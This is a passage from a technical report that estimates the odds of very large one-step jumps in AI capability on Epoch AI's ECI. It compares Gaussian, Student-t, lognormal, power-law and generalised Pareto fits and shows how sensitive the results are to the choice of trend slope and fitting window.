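| 10 | $1 \times 10^{-13}$ | $1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| 30 | $9 \times 10^{-30}$ | $6 \times 10^{-39}$ | $5 \times 10^{-48}$ |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | $10^{-436}$ | $10^{-1794}$ | $10^{-7281}$ |

Going from three degrees of freedom to five lowers the odds of a five-year jump by a factor of about 160, though the change would be very hard to notice in 12 data points. Statisticians often choose the degrees of freedom partly for convenience. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021), for example, uses four as a compromise between heavy tails and similarity to a Gaussian. That may be sensible when the goal is to stop a few outliers from distorting a regression, but it isn't evidence about how often outliers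 of 71 points occur.

Replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution makes little difference within the range of the data. With three degrees of freedom, the Student-t gives a 13% chance that a set of 12 steps includes one at least as extreme as o1's, compared with 7% under the Gaussian. It also shares the Gaussian's most obvious defect, because it gives negative steps a 5% probability.

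With the standard deviation held at 1.54 points, the odds of a five-year jump peak at about one in 100,000 per step, near $\nu = 2.25$ degrees of freedom. They fall as $\nu$ gets closer to two, because the scale has to shrink towards zero to keep the standard deviation fixed. If the scale is held at 1.54 instead, as in the comparison of two curves in the made-up example of yearly test scores, the odds keep rising as $\nu$ falls. They are one in 81,000 per step with three degrees of freedom and one in 4,000 with two, where the standard deviation is infinite.

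Heavy tails also change how five years of progress would come about in one year. Under a Gaussian, letting the noise from several steps accumulate over a year raised the probability of a five-year gain by almost 400 orders of magnitude, because many moderately lucky steps are much more likely than one extremely lucky step. Under a Student-t with three degrees of freedom, accumulation only about doubles the probability, from about one in 61,000 per year for a jump in a single step to roughly one in 33,000 for all the year's steps combined. Nearly all years with a five-year gain would then contain one enormous step and several ordinary ones.

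### A year's progress in other technologies

The two reasons lead to much more similar answers when the noise is as large as it is for the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. The standard deviation there is about 0.76 normal years of progress, so a five-year gain in one year is only 5.3 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose a forecaster has estimated this standard deviation from five yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond used five in most of their tests so that they could make many forecasts from short histories. With $m=5$ and $\tau=1$, the forecast error follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and $\sqrt{A}$ is 1.10, which lowers the five-year threshold from 5.3 to 4.8. The probabilities are then about one in 230 for a five-year gain, one in 5,000 for a ten-year gain and one in 90,000 for a twenty-year gain.

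| Assumption about the yearly shock | Five years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation known | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-32}$ | $3 \times 10^{-138}$ |
| Gaussian, estimated from 16 changes | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Gaussian, estimated from 5 changes | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, standard deviation known | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |

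The last two rows are close, but new data would affect them very differently. If a forecaster uses a heavy tail only because the historical record is short, 11 more years of similar data would lower the chance of a five-year gain from one in 230 to one in 15,000. The same data would leave the odds roughly unchanged if the shocks themselves are heavy-tailed.

The one-in-230 figure applies to a forecaster who has only five years of data about a technology. It is not the frequency of five-year gains among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. They had longer histories for most of those technologies, and their forecasts improved as the window of past data grew. The best window they report was 16 changes, the longest in their main comparison.

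Farmer and Lafond checked whether real forecast errors follow the predicted Student-t distribution. They pooled the errors from all their technologies and horizons, measured how far their distribution was from the theoretical one, and compared that distance with the distances in 10,000 simulated datasets. The errors were consistent with the theory when they allowed for correlated shocks, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.21 on three measures of distance, but clearly inconsistent with it when they assumed uncorrelated shocks.

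This is good evidence for the middle of the distribution but much weaker evidence for the tail, because the measures compare cumulative probabilities, which can hardly differ where both are close to zero or one. Farmer and Lafond also simulated shocks with three and seven degrees of freedom to see whether heavy tails could explain why real errors were larger than expected. These shocks mostly increased errors at short horizons, whereas real errors were too large at long horizons as well. So heavy tails are not the main reason for the excess, but a rare, very large shock could still occur without much effect on these averages.

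### Epoch's prediction band

Epoch AI already uses Student-t distributions to predict the score of the next record-setting model. It starts from 500 bootstrap versions of the index, which are recalculations from resampled data that show how much the scores could have differed. In each version $d$, Epoch finds the record-setters again and fits a new line with intercept $a_d$ and slope $b_d$. It then averages the resulting predictions for a date $t$:

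$$F(\text{ECI}\mid t) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500} F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{\text{ECI}-a_d-b_dt}{s_d}\right).$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the residuals, $\nu_d$ is the degrees of freedom of the fit, and $F_\nu$ is the probability that a Student-t variable falls below a given value. A straight line uses two degrees of freedom, so a version with 13 record-setters has 11. The Student-t accounts for the small number of points around each line, and the 500 refits account for uncertainty about the scores and the line. The formula's heavy tails therefore come from limited data, and Epoch isn't claiming that AI progress is heavy-tailed.

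The published band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this average. For 3 September 2026, the trend value is 165.29 and the band runs from 161.99 to 170.83, which is 3.3 points below the trend to 5.5 points above it.

The upper edge implies that one record-setter in 20 should score more than 5.5 points above the line. Many distributions fit that condition but give different probabilities for scores further out. A Gaussian centred on the trend with its 95th percentile at 170.83 gives a score 71 points above the line a probability of $10^{-98}$. With the same 95th percentile, a Student-t with 11 degrees of freedom gives $6 \times 10^{-11}$, and one with three degrees of freedom gives $4 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 25,000.

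Checking the band against new models would do little to separate these curves. All 13 record-setters fall inside it, as expected, since Epoch fitted the line to them. A long run of future models might show that about 5% land above the upper edge. That would be a real success for the method, but it wouldn't favor any one curve, because all three put 5% of models there. At the recent pace of 6.9 records a year, a one-in-25,000 event would take about 3,600 years to appear on average.

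Another problem with averaging over the refits is that the versions with the heaviest tails dominate the result far from the line. Near the edges of the band, all 500 versions contribute, so a few odd ones hardly matter. But suppose 499 versions had 11 degrees of freedom and one had only six, because fewer models set records in it, and all of them had the same line and a residual standard deviation of 1.5 points. The version with six would supply more than 99% of the probability of a score 71 points above the line, yet it would not visibly change the published band.

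## What odds do lognormal and power-law fits give?

A lognormal distribution fitted to the 12 frontier steps gives a five-year jump a probability of about one in 145,000 per step, and a power law gives it about one in 14,000. Both allow only positive values, so they avoid the impossible negative steps of the Gaussian and Student-t fits, but they are also very sensitive to how the forecaster fits them.

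### Two meanings of "lognormal"

Forecasters use "lognormal" for two assumptions. One is that the logarithm of performance has Gaussian noise, as Farmer and Lafond assume for costs. On the ECI, this is the Gaussian case again, because the index already behaves somewhat like a logarithm. A gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Gaussian noise in the ECI therefore means lognormal noise in the time horizon, and a five-year jump still has a probability of $10^{-436}$.

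The other assumption is that the step sizes themselves are lognormal, so the logarithm of a step in ECI points follows a Gaussian. Luck then multiplies the typical step instead of adding points to it. Two standard deviations of luck add about 3 points under the Gaussian fit, but make a step 5.7 times as large as the median under the lognormal fit. Only this second assumption gives new odds, and the report uses it from here on.

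### Factors that multiply

Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, describes the usual explanation for lognormal sizes, which the economist Gibrat called the law of proportionate effect. Suppose that an organism of size $X_{j-1}$ grows or shrinks by a random factor $F_j$ that doesn't depend on its current size:

$$X_j = F_j X_{j-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln X_j = \ln X_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln F_i.$$

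The logarithm of the size is a sum of many independent terms. Such sums tend towards a Gaussian, so the size tends towards a lognormal.

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) found that some scientists publish at least fifty times as fast as others. According to Zener (1968), Shockley inferred from the shape of the distribution that a scientist's productivity is the product of several essentially independent factors. If an AI model's gain were also a product of, for example, five factors, a five-year jump of 44 times the median step would need each factor to be a little over twice its typical size. If the five contributions added up instead, doubling each would only double the step. This is only an analogy, because papers per scientist and points per model are different things.

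The natural logarithms of the 12 steps in Epoch AI's data have a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.868. The logarithm of the five-year threshold, 70.9 points, is 4.261. Its distance from the mean is

$$z = \frac{4.261 - 0.485}{0.868} \approx 4.35$$

standard deviations, compared with 44.7 when the calculation used points instead of logarithms. The Gaussian tail beyond 4.35 standard deviations contains a probability of $7 \times 10^{-6}$. For a ten-year jump, $z$ is 5.15 and the probability is $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. For a twenty-year jump, $z$ is 5.94 and the probability is $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$.

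The largest observed step, 6.03 points from o1-mini to o1, also would not be unusual under the lognormal fit. More than half of all sets of 12 lognormal steps would include one at least that large, compared with only 7% of Gaussian sets.

The smallest steps, however, have the most influence on the odds of a huge one. Taking logarithms stretches the differences between small numbers, so the steps of 0.29 and 0.45 points lie further below the average than most other steps lie above it, which widens the fitted distribution. Both steps come from variants, GPT-5 Pro and o3-pro, that OpenAI released within two months of the original models. If a forecaster adds these two gains to the next steps instead of counting them as separate records, the standard deviation of the logarithms falls to 0.57, and the probability of a five-year jump falls by a factor of about 12,000, to $6 \times 10^{-10}$. Removing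 the step from o1-mini to o1 lowers the probability by a factor of only 12. It is hard to see why the odds of a breakthrough should depend so much on the size of two minor releases, which may reflect nothing but measurement error.

The standard deviation of 0.868 is estimated from only 12 steps, so the Student-t correction for an unknown variance applies to the logarithms too. Dividing 4.35 by 1.04 gives 4.18, which a Student-t with 11 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $8 \times 10^{-4}$. The odds of a five-year jump are then one in 1,300, compared with one in 4,600 for a ten-year jump and one in 15,000 for a twenty-year jump. The correction raises the five-year odds by a factor of about 110, even though the steps are still assumed to be lognormal. It also makes the expected size of the next step infinite, for the same mathematical reason as in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

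### Sizes without a typical scale

Under a power law, the probability of a jump larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$, where $a$ is the tail exponent. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, shows that power laws are the only distributions with the same shape at every scale. For example, if 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, then 2-megabyte files are a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. If AI jumps followed a power law, a ten-year jump would be as likely relative to a five-year jump as a ten-month jump is relative to a five-month jump.

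Power laws can arise from cumulative advantage, in which things that are already large attract more growth. In a simple web model that Mitzenmacher describes, each new page links to one existing page, chosen at random with probability $r$ and otherwise in proportion to the links each page already has. A few pages become very popular, and the number of links follows a power law with tail exponent $1/(1-r)$. If half of the links are random, the exponent is 2. Newman considers this kind of process the most widely accepted explanation for the distribution of citations and city populations.

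Cascades can also produce power laws. In a forest-fire model that Newman describes, trees slowly fill the empty squares of a grid. Lightning occasionally strikes a tree and burns every tree connected to it. Fires stay small when trees are sparse. As the forest fills in, the connected areas grow until a single strike can burn a large part of the grid, which makes room for new growth. The forest therefore tends to return to the critical density, at which connected areas have no typical size.

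Neither process clearly resembles AI development. Cumulative advantage explains totals that build up over time, like citations, but a frontier step happens once. A cascade seems closer, since one discovery might make several others possible, but nobody has a measured model of such cascades that would give an exponent for the ECI.

Theory doesn't clearly favour one family over the other, either. Mitzenmacher emphasises that seemingly trivial changes to a model can turn a lognormal into a power law. Newman describes a case where the choice of distribution depends only on when growth stops. If quantities grow exponentially and each has a constant chance of stopping at any moment, their final sizes follow a power law. If they all grow by random factors for the same number of periods, their sizes are roughly lognormal. A forecaster who believes improvements compound would still need to know whether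 projects run for a fixed time or end at random to choose between them.

### The Hill estimator, line by line

Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the usual approach is to fit it only above some threshold $u$. If $X$ follows a power law above $u$, then $\ln(X/u)$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/a$. Averaging these logarithms and taking the reciprocal therefore gives an estimate of $a$. This is the Hill estimator:

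$$\hat a = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{x_i}{u}\right]^{-1},$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ largest values and $u$ is the next largest. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, derive it by maximum likelihood and recommend it over fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot, which can give badly wrong exponents. (They and Newman quote the exponent of the density, which is one higher than the tail exponent.)

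Six of the 12 frontier steps are larger than 2.01 points, the step to GPT-5.2 Pro.

| New record | Step (points) | Step divided by 2.01 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.03 | 3.000 | 1.099 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | 1.572 | 0.452 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.77 | 1.378 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | 1.239 | 0.214 |
| o3 | 2.43 | 1.209 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.33 | 1.159 | 0.148 |

The logarithms add up to 2.42 and have a mean of 0.404, so the estimated tail exponent is $1/0.404 \approx 2.48$. Half of the steps are above the threshold, which makes the probability of a five-year jump

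$$\frac{6}{12} \times \left(\frac{70.9}{2.01}\right)^{-2.48} \approx 7 \times 10^{-5}$$

per step. At 6.9 steps a year, the average wait for one would be about 2,000 years. Doubling the size of the jump divides the probability by $2^{2.48}$, or about 5.6, however large the jump already is. A ten-year jump therefore has a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ and a twenty-year jump $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

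The estimate depends heavily on the threshold. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) explains that using too few values gives an estimate with a large variance, while using too many is likely to bias it by including values outside the tail. Raising the threshold to 2.33 points, which leaves five steps, gives an exponent of 3.3 and a probability of $6 \times 10^{-6}$ for a five-year jump. Lowering it to 1.15 points, which brings in eight steps, gives an exponent of 1.2 and a probability of one in 180. The second result is almost certainly biased. A power law would put many steps just above 1.15 points, but the next one up is 1.96. This gap lowers the estimated exponent, which makes the tail look heavier.

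### How much six steps can show about an exponent

Even with the threshold fixed at 2.01 points, the exponent is very uncertain. Its standard error is about $\hat a/\sqrt{k} = 2.48/\sqrt{6} \approx 1.0$. The probability of a five-year jump is 2 in 1,000 per step with an exponent of 1.5, about one standard error below the estimate, and 2 in a million with an exponent of 3.5, about one standard error above it. The odds differ by a factor of about 1,200 across that range.

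Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 observations as a rule of thumb for reliable estimates. *Measuring heavy-tailedness of distributions* (2017) concludes that a good estimate from 30 or fewer observations is unrealistic when the power law emerges only slowly as values grow, because the sample very probably doesn't contain enough information about the tail.

Small samples also tend to make the tail look thinner than it is. With six values from an exact power law, the Hill estimate of the exponent is 20% too high on average. Correcting for this lowers the exponent from 2.48 to 2.06 and raises the probability of a five-year jump to one in 3,100. Large samples can have the same problem. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* tests the estimator on simulated data from Lévy-stable distributions, which arise from sums of heavy-tailed shocks. With 10,000 values and a true exponent of 1.8, using as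 many of them as a standard rule recommends gives an estimate of about 2.85, which would wrongly imply that the variance is finite.

Another way to handle the uncertainty is to average over all possible exponents, weighting each by how well it fits the six steps. If a forecaster starts by treating an exponent between 1 and 2 as no more or less likely than one between 2 and 4, or any other range whose ends differ by a factor of two, the average has a simple form:

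$$P(X > x) = \frac{6}{12}\left(1 + \frac{\ln(x/2.01)}{2.42}\right)^{-6}.$$

Averaging over the possible exponents, weighted by their probability, gives odds of one in 450 for a five-year jump, one in 900 for a ten-year jump and one in 1,600 for a twenty-year jump. The five-year probability is 30 times what the single best exponent gives. The heaviest tails dominate the average, as they do in Epoch's 500 refits. The exponent has only a 4% chance of being below 1, but exponents in that range contribute 55% of the probability of a five-year jump.

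### When the average stops meaning anything

A tail exponent below 1 would be very strange for AI progress. A power law has infinite variance if its tail exponent is 2 or less, and an infinite mean if it is 1 or less. Any real sample still has a finite average, but when the mean is infinite, that average doesn't predict the average of the next sample. Newman estimates exponents of about 0.8 for the intensity of wars and solar flares, where one extreme event can be larger than all earlier ones combined.

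For the ECI, the estimated exponent of 2.48 is only half a standard error above the point where the variance becomes infinite, so the standard deviation of 1.54 points used in the Gaussian calculation might not settle at a fixed value as more models are added. An exponent below 1 would be worse, because the average step would also keep growing as larger jumps entered the record. Without a stable trend to define a normal year's progress, the odds of a five-year jump would have no clear meaning. A forecaster who finds the trend's steadiness convincing could reasonably rule out exponents below 1, which would roughly halve the averaged odds.

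In practice, power laws also hold only up to some limit. In the forest-fire model, no fire can be larger than the grid. AI developers have limited chips, electricity and time, and no model can gain more points than the available benchmarks can measure. Clauset and colleagues include a power law with an exponential cutoff among their standard alternatives. Multiplying the exceedance probability in the ECI fit by $e^{-(x-u)/c}$ adds a similar cutoff, and a smaller $c$ makes the tail bend down earlier.

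With a cutoff of $c = 20$ points, the probability of a step as large as o1's would fall only from 3.3% to 2.7%. The probability of a five-year jump would fall from $7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and that of a twenty-year jump from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-12}$. No step so far is close to 20 points, so the data can't show whether such a cutoff exists. An argument for one has to rest on knowledge of what limits a single model's gain.

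### Fitting only the tail

The generalised Pareto distribution lets the data choose between a power law, an exponential tail and a hard upper limit. It is the standard choice for engineers who estimate extreme floods, for example, because they care about the largest values and don't want the ordinary ones to determine the fit. If $y$ is the amount by which a value exceeds a threshold, the distribution is

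$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a power-law tail with exponent $1/\xi$. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A negative $\xi$ gives an upper limit at $\sigma/|\xi|$ above the threshold.

The justification is a theorem similar to the central limit theorem. For a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. A Student-t gives $\xi = 1/\nu$, and both the Gaussian and the lognormal give $\xi = 0$. The theorem doesn't establish how high the threshold has to be, and 2.01 points, roughly the middle of the 12 steps, is probably too low.

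Fitting the distribution to the same six steps by maximum likelihood gives $\xi \approx 0.11$ (a tail exponent of almost 9) and $\sigma \approx 1.06$ points. The probability of a five-year jump is then about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. The Hill result is far higher because the Hill estimator assumes that the power law already holds exactly at 2.01 points, which forces $\sigma = \xi u$. Without that constraint, a thinner tail fits the six steps slightly better.

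The standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.45, so the estimate is compatible with very different tails. One standard error above the estimate, with $\sigma$ refitted, a five-year jump has a probability of about one in 2,000. One standard error below it, no step can be larger than about 7.7 points, and a five-year jump has a probability of exactly zero. If the step from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 was about 8 points, it exceeded that limit.

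### The odds side by side

The table compares the families using the same 12 steps and thresholds of 71, 142 and 284 points. The yearly figures assume 6.9 independent steps a year. This assumption makes them slightly too high in the rows that average over unknown parameters, because all of a year's steps share the same parameters.

| Fitted distribution | 5 years, per step | 10 years, per step | 20 years, per step | 5 years, per year | 10 years, per year | 20 years, per year |
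|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $10^{-436}$ | $10^{-1794}$ | $10^{-7281}$ | $10^{-435}$ | $10^{-1793}$ | $10^{-7280}$ |
| Gaussian, variance unknown (Student-t, 11 degrees of freedom) | $7 \times 10^{-14}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ | $1 \times 10^{-20}$ | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | $9 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Generalised Pareto | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1 \times 10^{-11}$ | $4 \times 10^{-14}$ | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
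| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Lognormal | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Power law, exponent 2.48 | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
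| Lognormal, variance unknown | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Power law, exponent unknown | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-2}$ | $8 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ |

Most of the variation comes from how fast each curve falls between the largest observed step, 6 points, and the 71 points of a five-year jump. The two curves are close at the start of this range, where the lognormal falls about as fast as a power law with an exponent of 2.2. The lognormal even gives higher odds than the fitted power law between roughly 2.4 and 22 points. But it keeps getting steeper, and at 71 points it falls as fast as a power law with an exponent of 5.2. Going from a five-year to a ten-year jump divides the lognormal odds by about 50, and going from ten to twenty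 years divides them by almost 100. The power-law odds fall by a factor of 5.6 each time.

Uncertainty about the parameters matters even more than the choice between these two families. The power law makes a five-year jump 11 times as likely as the lognormal does when the parameters are fixed at their best estimates, but only about three times as likely when uncertainty about them is included. Including that uncertainty also makes both probabilities much higher. Much of that increase comes from having only 12 steps of data. Five more years at the recent pace would bring the total to about 48. If those had the same spread as the first 12, the odds that a given step is a five-year jump would fall from one in 1,300 to about one in 24,000 under the lognormal, and from one in 450 to about one in 3,700 under the power law.

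## How do the baseline trend and the fitting window change the answer?

The odds so far all rest on one baseline trend, 14.2 ECI points a year, and one fitting window, from September 2024 to June 2026. Other choices would also be reasonable and could change the odds. The slope of the trend sets how many points count as five years. The window determines which frontier steps go into the fit, and therefore how wide the noise looks. The shape of the curve determines whether a surprisingly high score counts as noise, because a curve that bends or breaks in the right place can pass through that score.

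### A slower yardstick

Epoch AI's flatter line, for non-reasoning models, rises by about 6.4 points a year. If a forecaster thinks that reasoning models brought a temporary spurt and that 6.4 points is a normal year's progress, five years of progress comes to 32 points instead of 71.

If the slope changes but the noise stays as fitted to the 12 frontier steps, the threshold for a five-year jump falls from 44.7 to 19.4 standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian probability of such a jump then rises by more than 350 orders of magnitude, from $10^{-436}$ to about $10^{-83}$ per step. Under the power law with exponent 2.48, the probability rises by a factor of seven, from 7 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000.

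The choice of baseline doesn't change how likely the next model is to score 32 points higher, but that step counts as five years of progress on the slow baseline and 2.3 years on the fast one. Two people who agree completely about the future of AI can therefore give very different odds of a five-year jump. They would find out sooner that they agree if they stated their forecasts in points.

The slow slope is also unreliable because it depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and held the record for almost a year. Refitting the line to the other nine non-reasoning record-setters gives 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. A five-year jump is then 54 points, with a probability of $10^{-247}$ under the Gaussian and about 1.5 in 10,000 under the power law. Leaving out a single model therefore changes the Gaussian probability by more than 160 orders of magnitude and the power-law probability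 by a factor of 3.6.

The slope for reasoning models is steadier. It is 14.0 points a year for the six record-setters from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 16.7 for the eight from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which used data up to December 2025 and a different kind of fit, put the recent slope at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Across that interval, a five-year jump ranges from 65 to 90 points. As the jump gets larger, the Gaussian odds fall from $10^{-365}$ to $10^{-711}$, and the power-law odds fall from 9 to 4 in 100,000.

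### Why thin tails magnify an error in the slope

Let $b$ be the slope of the baseline trend, so that an $N$-year jump is a step larger than $T = Nb$. If the slope is wrong by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the threshold is wrong by $\varepsilon T$. Raising the threshold by that amount cuts off a sliver of the tail with area $f(T)\,\varepsilon T$, where $f$ is the density of the fitted distribution. As a share of the whole exceedance probability, the sliver is $\varepsilon$ times

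$$E(T) = \frac{T f(T)}{P(X > T)}.$$

So $E$ is roughly the percentage by which the odds fall when the baseline gets 1% steeper. (If $E\varepsilon$ is large, the odds are multiplied by about $e^{-E\varepsilon}$ instead.)

For a power law with tail exponent $a$, the density is $a\,P(X>T)/T$, so $E$ equals $a$ for a jump of any size. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the tail formula gives $f(T)/P(X>T) \approx z/s$ far from the mean, so $E \approx zT/s$. Since $z$ grows in proportion to $T$, $E$ grows with the square of the jump. For a jump of 71 points, $E$ is $44.7 \times 70.9 / 1.537$, or about 2,060.

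| Distribution fitted to the 12 steps | $E$ at 71 points | Effect on the odds of a 1% steeper baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 2.48 | 2.5 | 2.4% lower |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.1 | 3% lower |
| Lognormal | 5.2 | 5% lower |
| Gaussian | 2,060 | a billion times lower |

Nobody knows the slope to within 1%, so a forecaster should average over the plausible values. If 14.2 and 6.4 points a year are equally likely, the power law gives a five-year jump odds of 3 in 10,000, and both baselines contribute. The Gaussian gives half of $10^{-83}$, with a negligible contribution from the faster baseline. Even if the slower baseline had only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the Gaussian odds would be about $10^{-89}$, almost entirely from that baseline. A Gaussian estimate therefore depends mostly on the slowest baseline the forecaster is willing to consider.

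### Slower progress also comes in smaller steps

Changing the slope while holding the noise fixed isolates the slope's effect, but it is an odd assumption because it combines the trend from one period with the noise from another. If steps still averaged 2.15 points while the trend fell to 6.4 points a year, developers would set only three records a year instead of seven.

For non-reasoning models, the nine steps between the ten record-setters have a mean of 1.27 points and a standard deviation of 0.70, less than half the standard deviation for reasoning models. With these values, a 32-point jump is 43.8 standard deviations above the mean and has a Gaussian probability of $10^{-418}$. This is close to the $10^{-436}$ for reasoning models but far from the $10^{-83}$ that comes from mixing the two periods. A power law fitted to the four largest of the nine steps has an exponent of 2.58 and gives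 odds of 9 in 100,000 for a five-year jump, compared with 7 in 100,000 for reasoning models.

This is expected from Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster-improving technologies are also noisier. If the noise grows in proportion to the slope, a five-year jump is about as likely in a slow period as in a fast one. Under the lognormal, however, the probability falls from $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The logarithms of the nine steps are less spread out, mainly because the earlier period had no steps quite as small, relative to its average, as those of o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro.

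So the large effect of the slope applies only if one expects the old trend to return while the steps between individual models stay as large as the recent ones. That could happen if developers released fewer models, with more improvements in each.

### Starting the window earlier or later

The 12 steps start from o1-mini. Starting from GPT-4 instead adds five steps of 0.32, 1.10, 1.19, 1.20 and 6.64 points. The 6.64-point step is the one up to o1-mini.

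With 17 steps, the mean hardly changes (2.13 points), but the standard deviation rises to 1.81. At the faster slope, the Gaussian probability of a five-year jump rises from $10^{-436}$ to about $10^{-315}$. If the power-law threshold stays at 2.01 points, which seven of the 17 steps exceed, the estimated exponent falls from 2.48 to 1.93 and the odds rise about sixfold, to 4 in 10,000. The lognormal odds rise only from 7 in a million to 11 in a million, because the longer window also contains several ordinary steps and one very small one.

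The step to o1-mini causes the whole increase in the Gaussian and power-law odds. If the window included the four small steps but not that one, the Gaussian probability would fall to $10^{-505}$ and the power-law probability to 5 or 6 in 100,000.

Starting the window later has an even bigger effect. In the table, the slope stays at 14.2 points a year and the power-law threshold at 2.01 points, and only the first model in the window changes.

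| First model in the window | Steps | Gaussian | Power-law exponent | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 17 | $10^{-315}$ | 1.93 | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 12 | $10^{-436}$ | 2.48 | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| o1, December 2024 | 11 | $10^{-1082}$ | 3.77 | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The power law's odds depend heavily on the fitting window but barely on the slope of the baseline trend. They vary by a factor of more than 600 in this table because the window changes the exponent, which applies over the whole distance from 2 points to 71. Changing the slope only moves the threshold along the same curve.

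Starting the fit at o1 avoids comparing o1-mini, the small version of its family, with a full-sized model. Starting at GPT-4 uses the most data. It also gives a power-law exponent below 2, which implies infinite variance. A forecaster who accepts that fit therefore has no reason to trust the standard deviation of 1.81 used in the Gaussian fit.

Starting the window earlier would add even larger steps. For its study of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include models from before 2023. In that edition of the index, GPT-3.5 beat the previous record by 8.7 points in March 2022, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 7.2 points a year later. The scores are rough (the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122) and come from a different edition, so these two steps can't simply be added to the other 17. But they suggest the quiet stretch since early 2025 is not typical of the longer record.

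### When a surprise counts as trend

o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. The trend line for non-reasoning models gives an expected score of 134.3 on its release date, so o1 was 8.4 points above the line, or 16 months ahead of it. The ten models that define the line scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, which puts o1 more than four standard deviations above it.

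On the line for reasoning models, the expected score on the same day was 141.0, and o1 was only 1.6 points above it. The other 6.7 points of o1's gap above the first line are now counted as part of the trend. The second line starts 4.7 points above the first on the day o1-mini came out, and it climbs more than twice as fast. Using two lines instead of one therefore replaces a large residual with a level shift followed by ordinary noise.

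o1 still doesn't look surprising against a single line fitted to all 18 record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The line's slope is 13.6 points a year, close to the reasoning slope, but GPT-4 sits 9.3 points above it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.2 points below. The residuals have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 1.16 around the reasoning line alone. If the noise is scatter around a fixed line, the Gaussian probability of a score five years' growth above the line rises from $10^{-819}$ with the reasoning line to about $10^{-99}$ with the single line, although the slope barely changes. A badly fitting line makes large jumps look more likely because its misfit adds to the estimated noise.

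Epoch AI based its choice of two lines on an April 2026 study of the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The study compared eight candidate trends. Three were a single line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line with at most one break, determined from the data. The other five were curves that accelerate smoothly: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power of time, an exponential and a hyperbola.

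Epoch tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each one to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. It compared the curves mainly by their average error up to six months ahead. It also dropped observations in turn to see whether the ranking changed, and tried four ways of preparing the data, such as using only the main numbered releases of three companies. On the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend roughly two to three times as fast afterwards.

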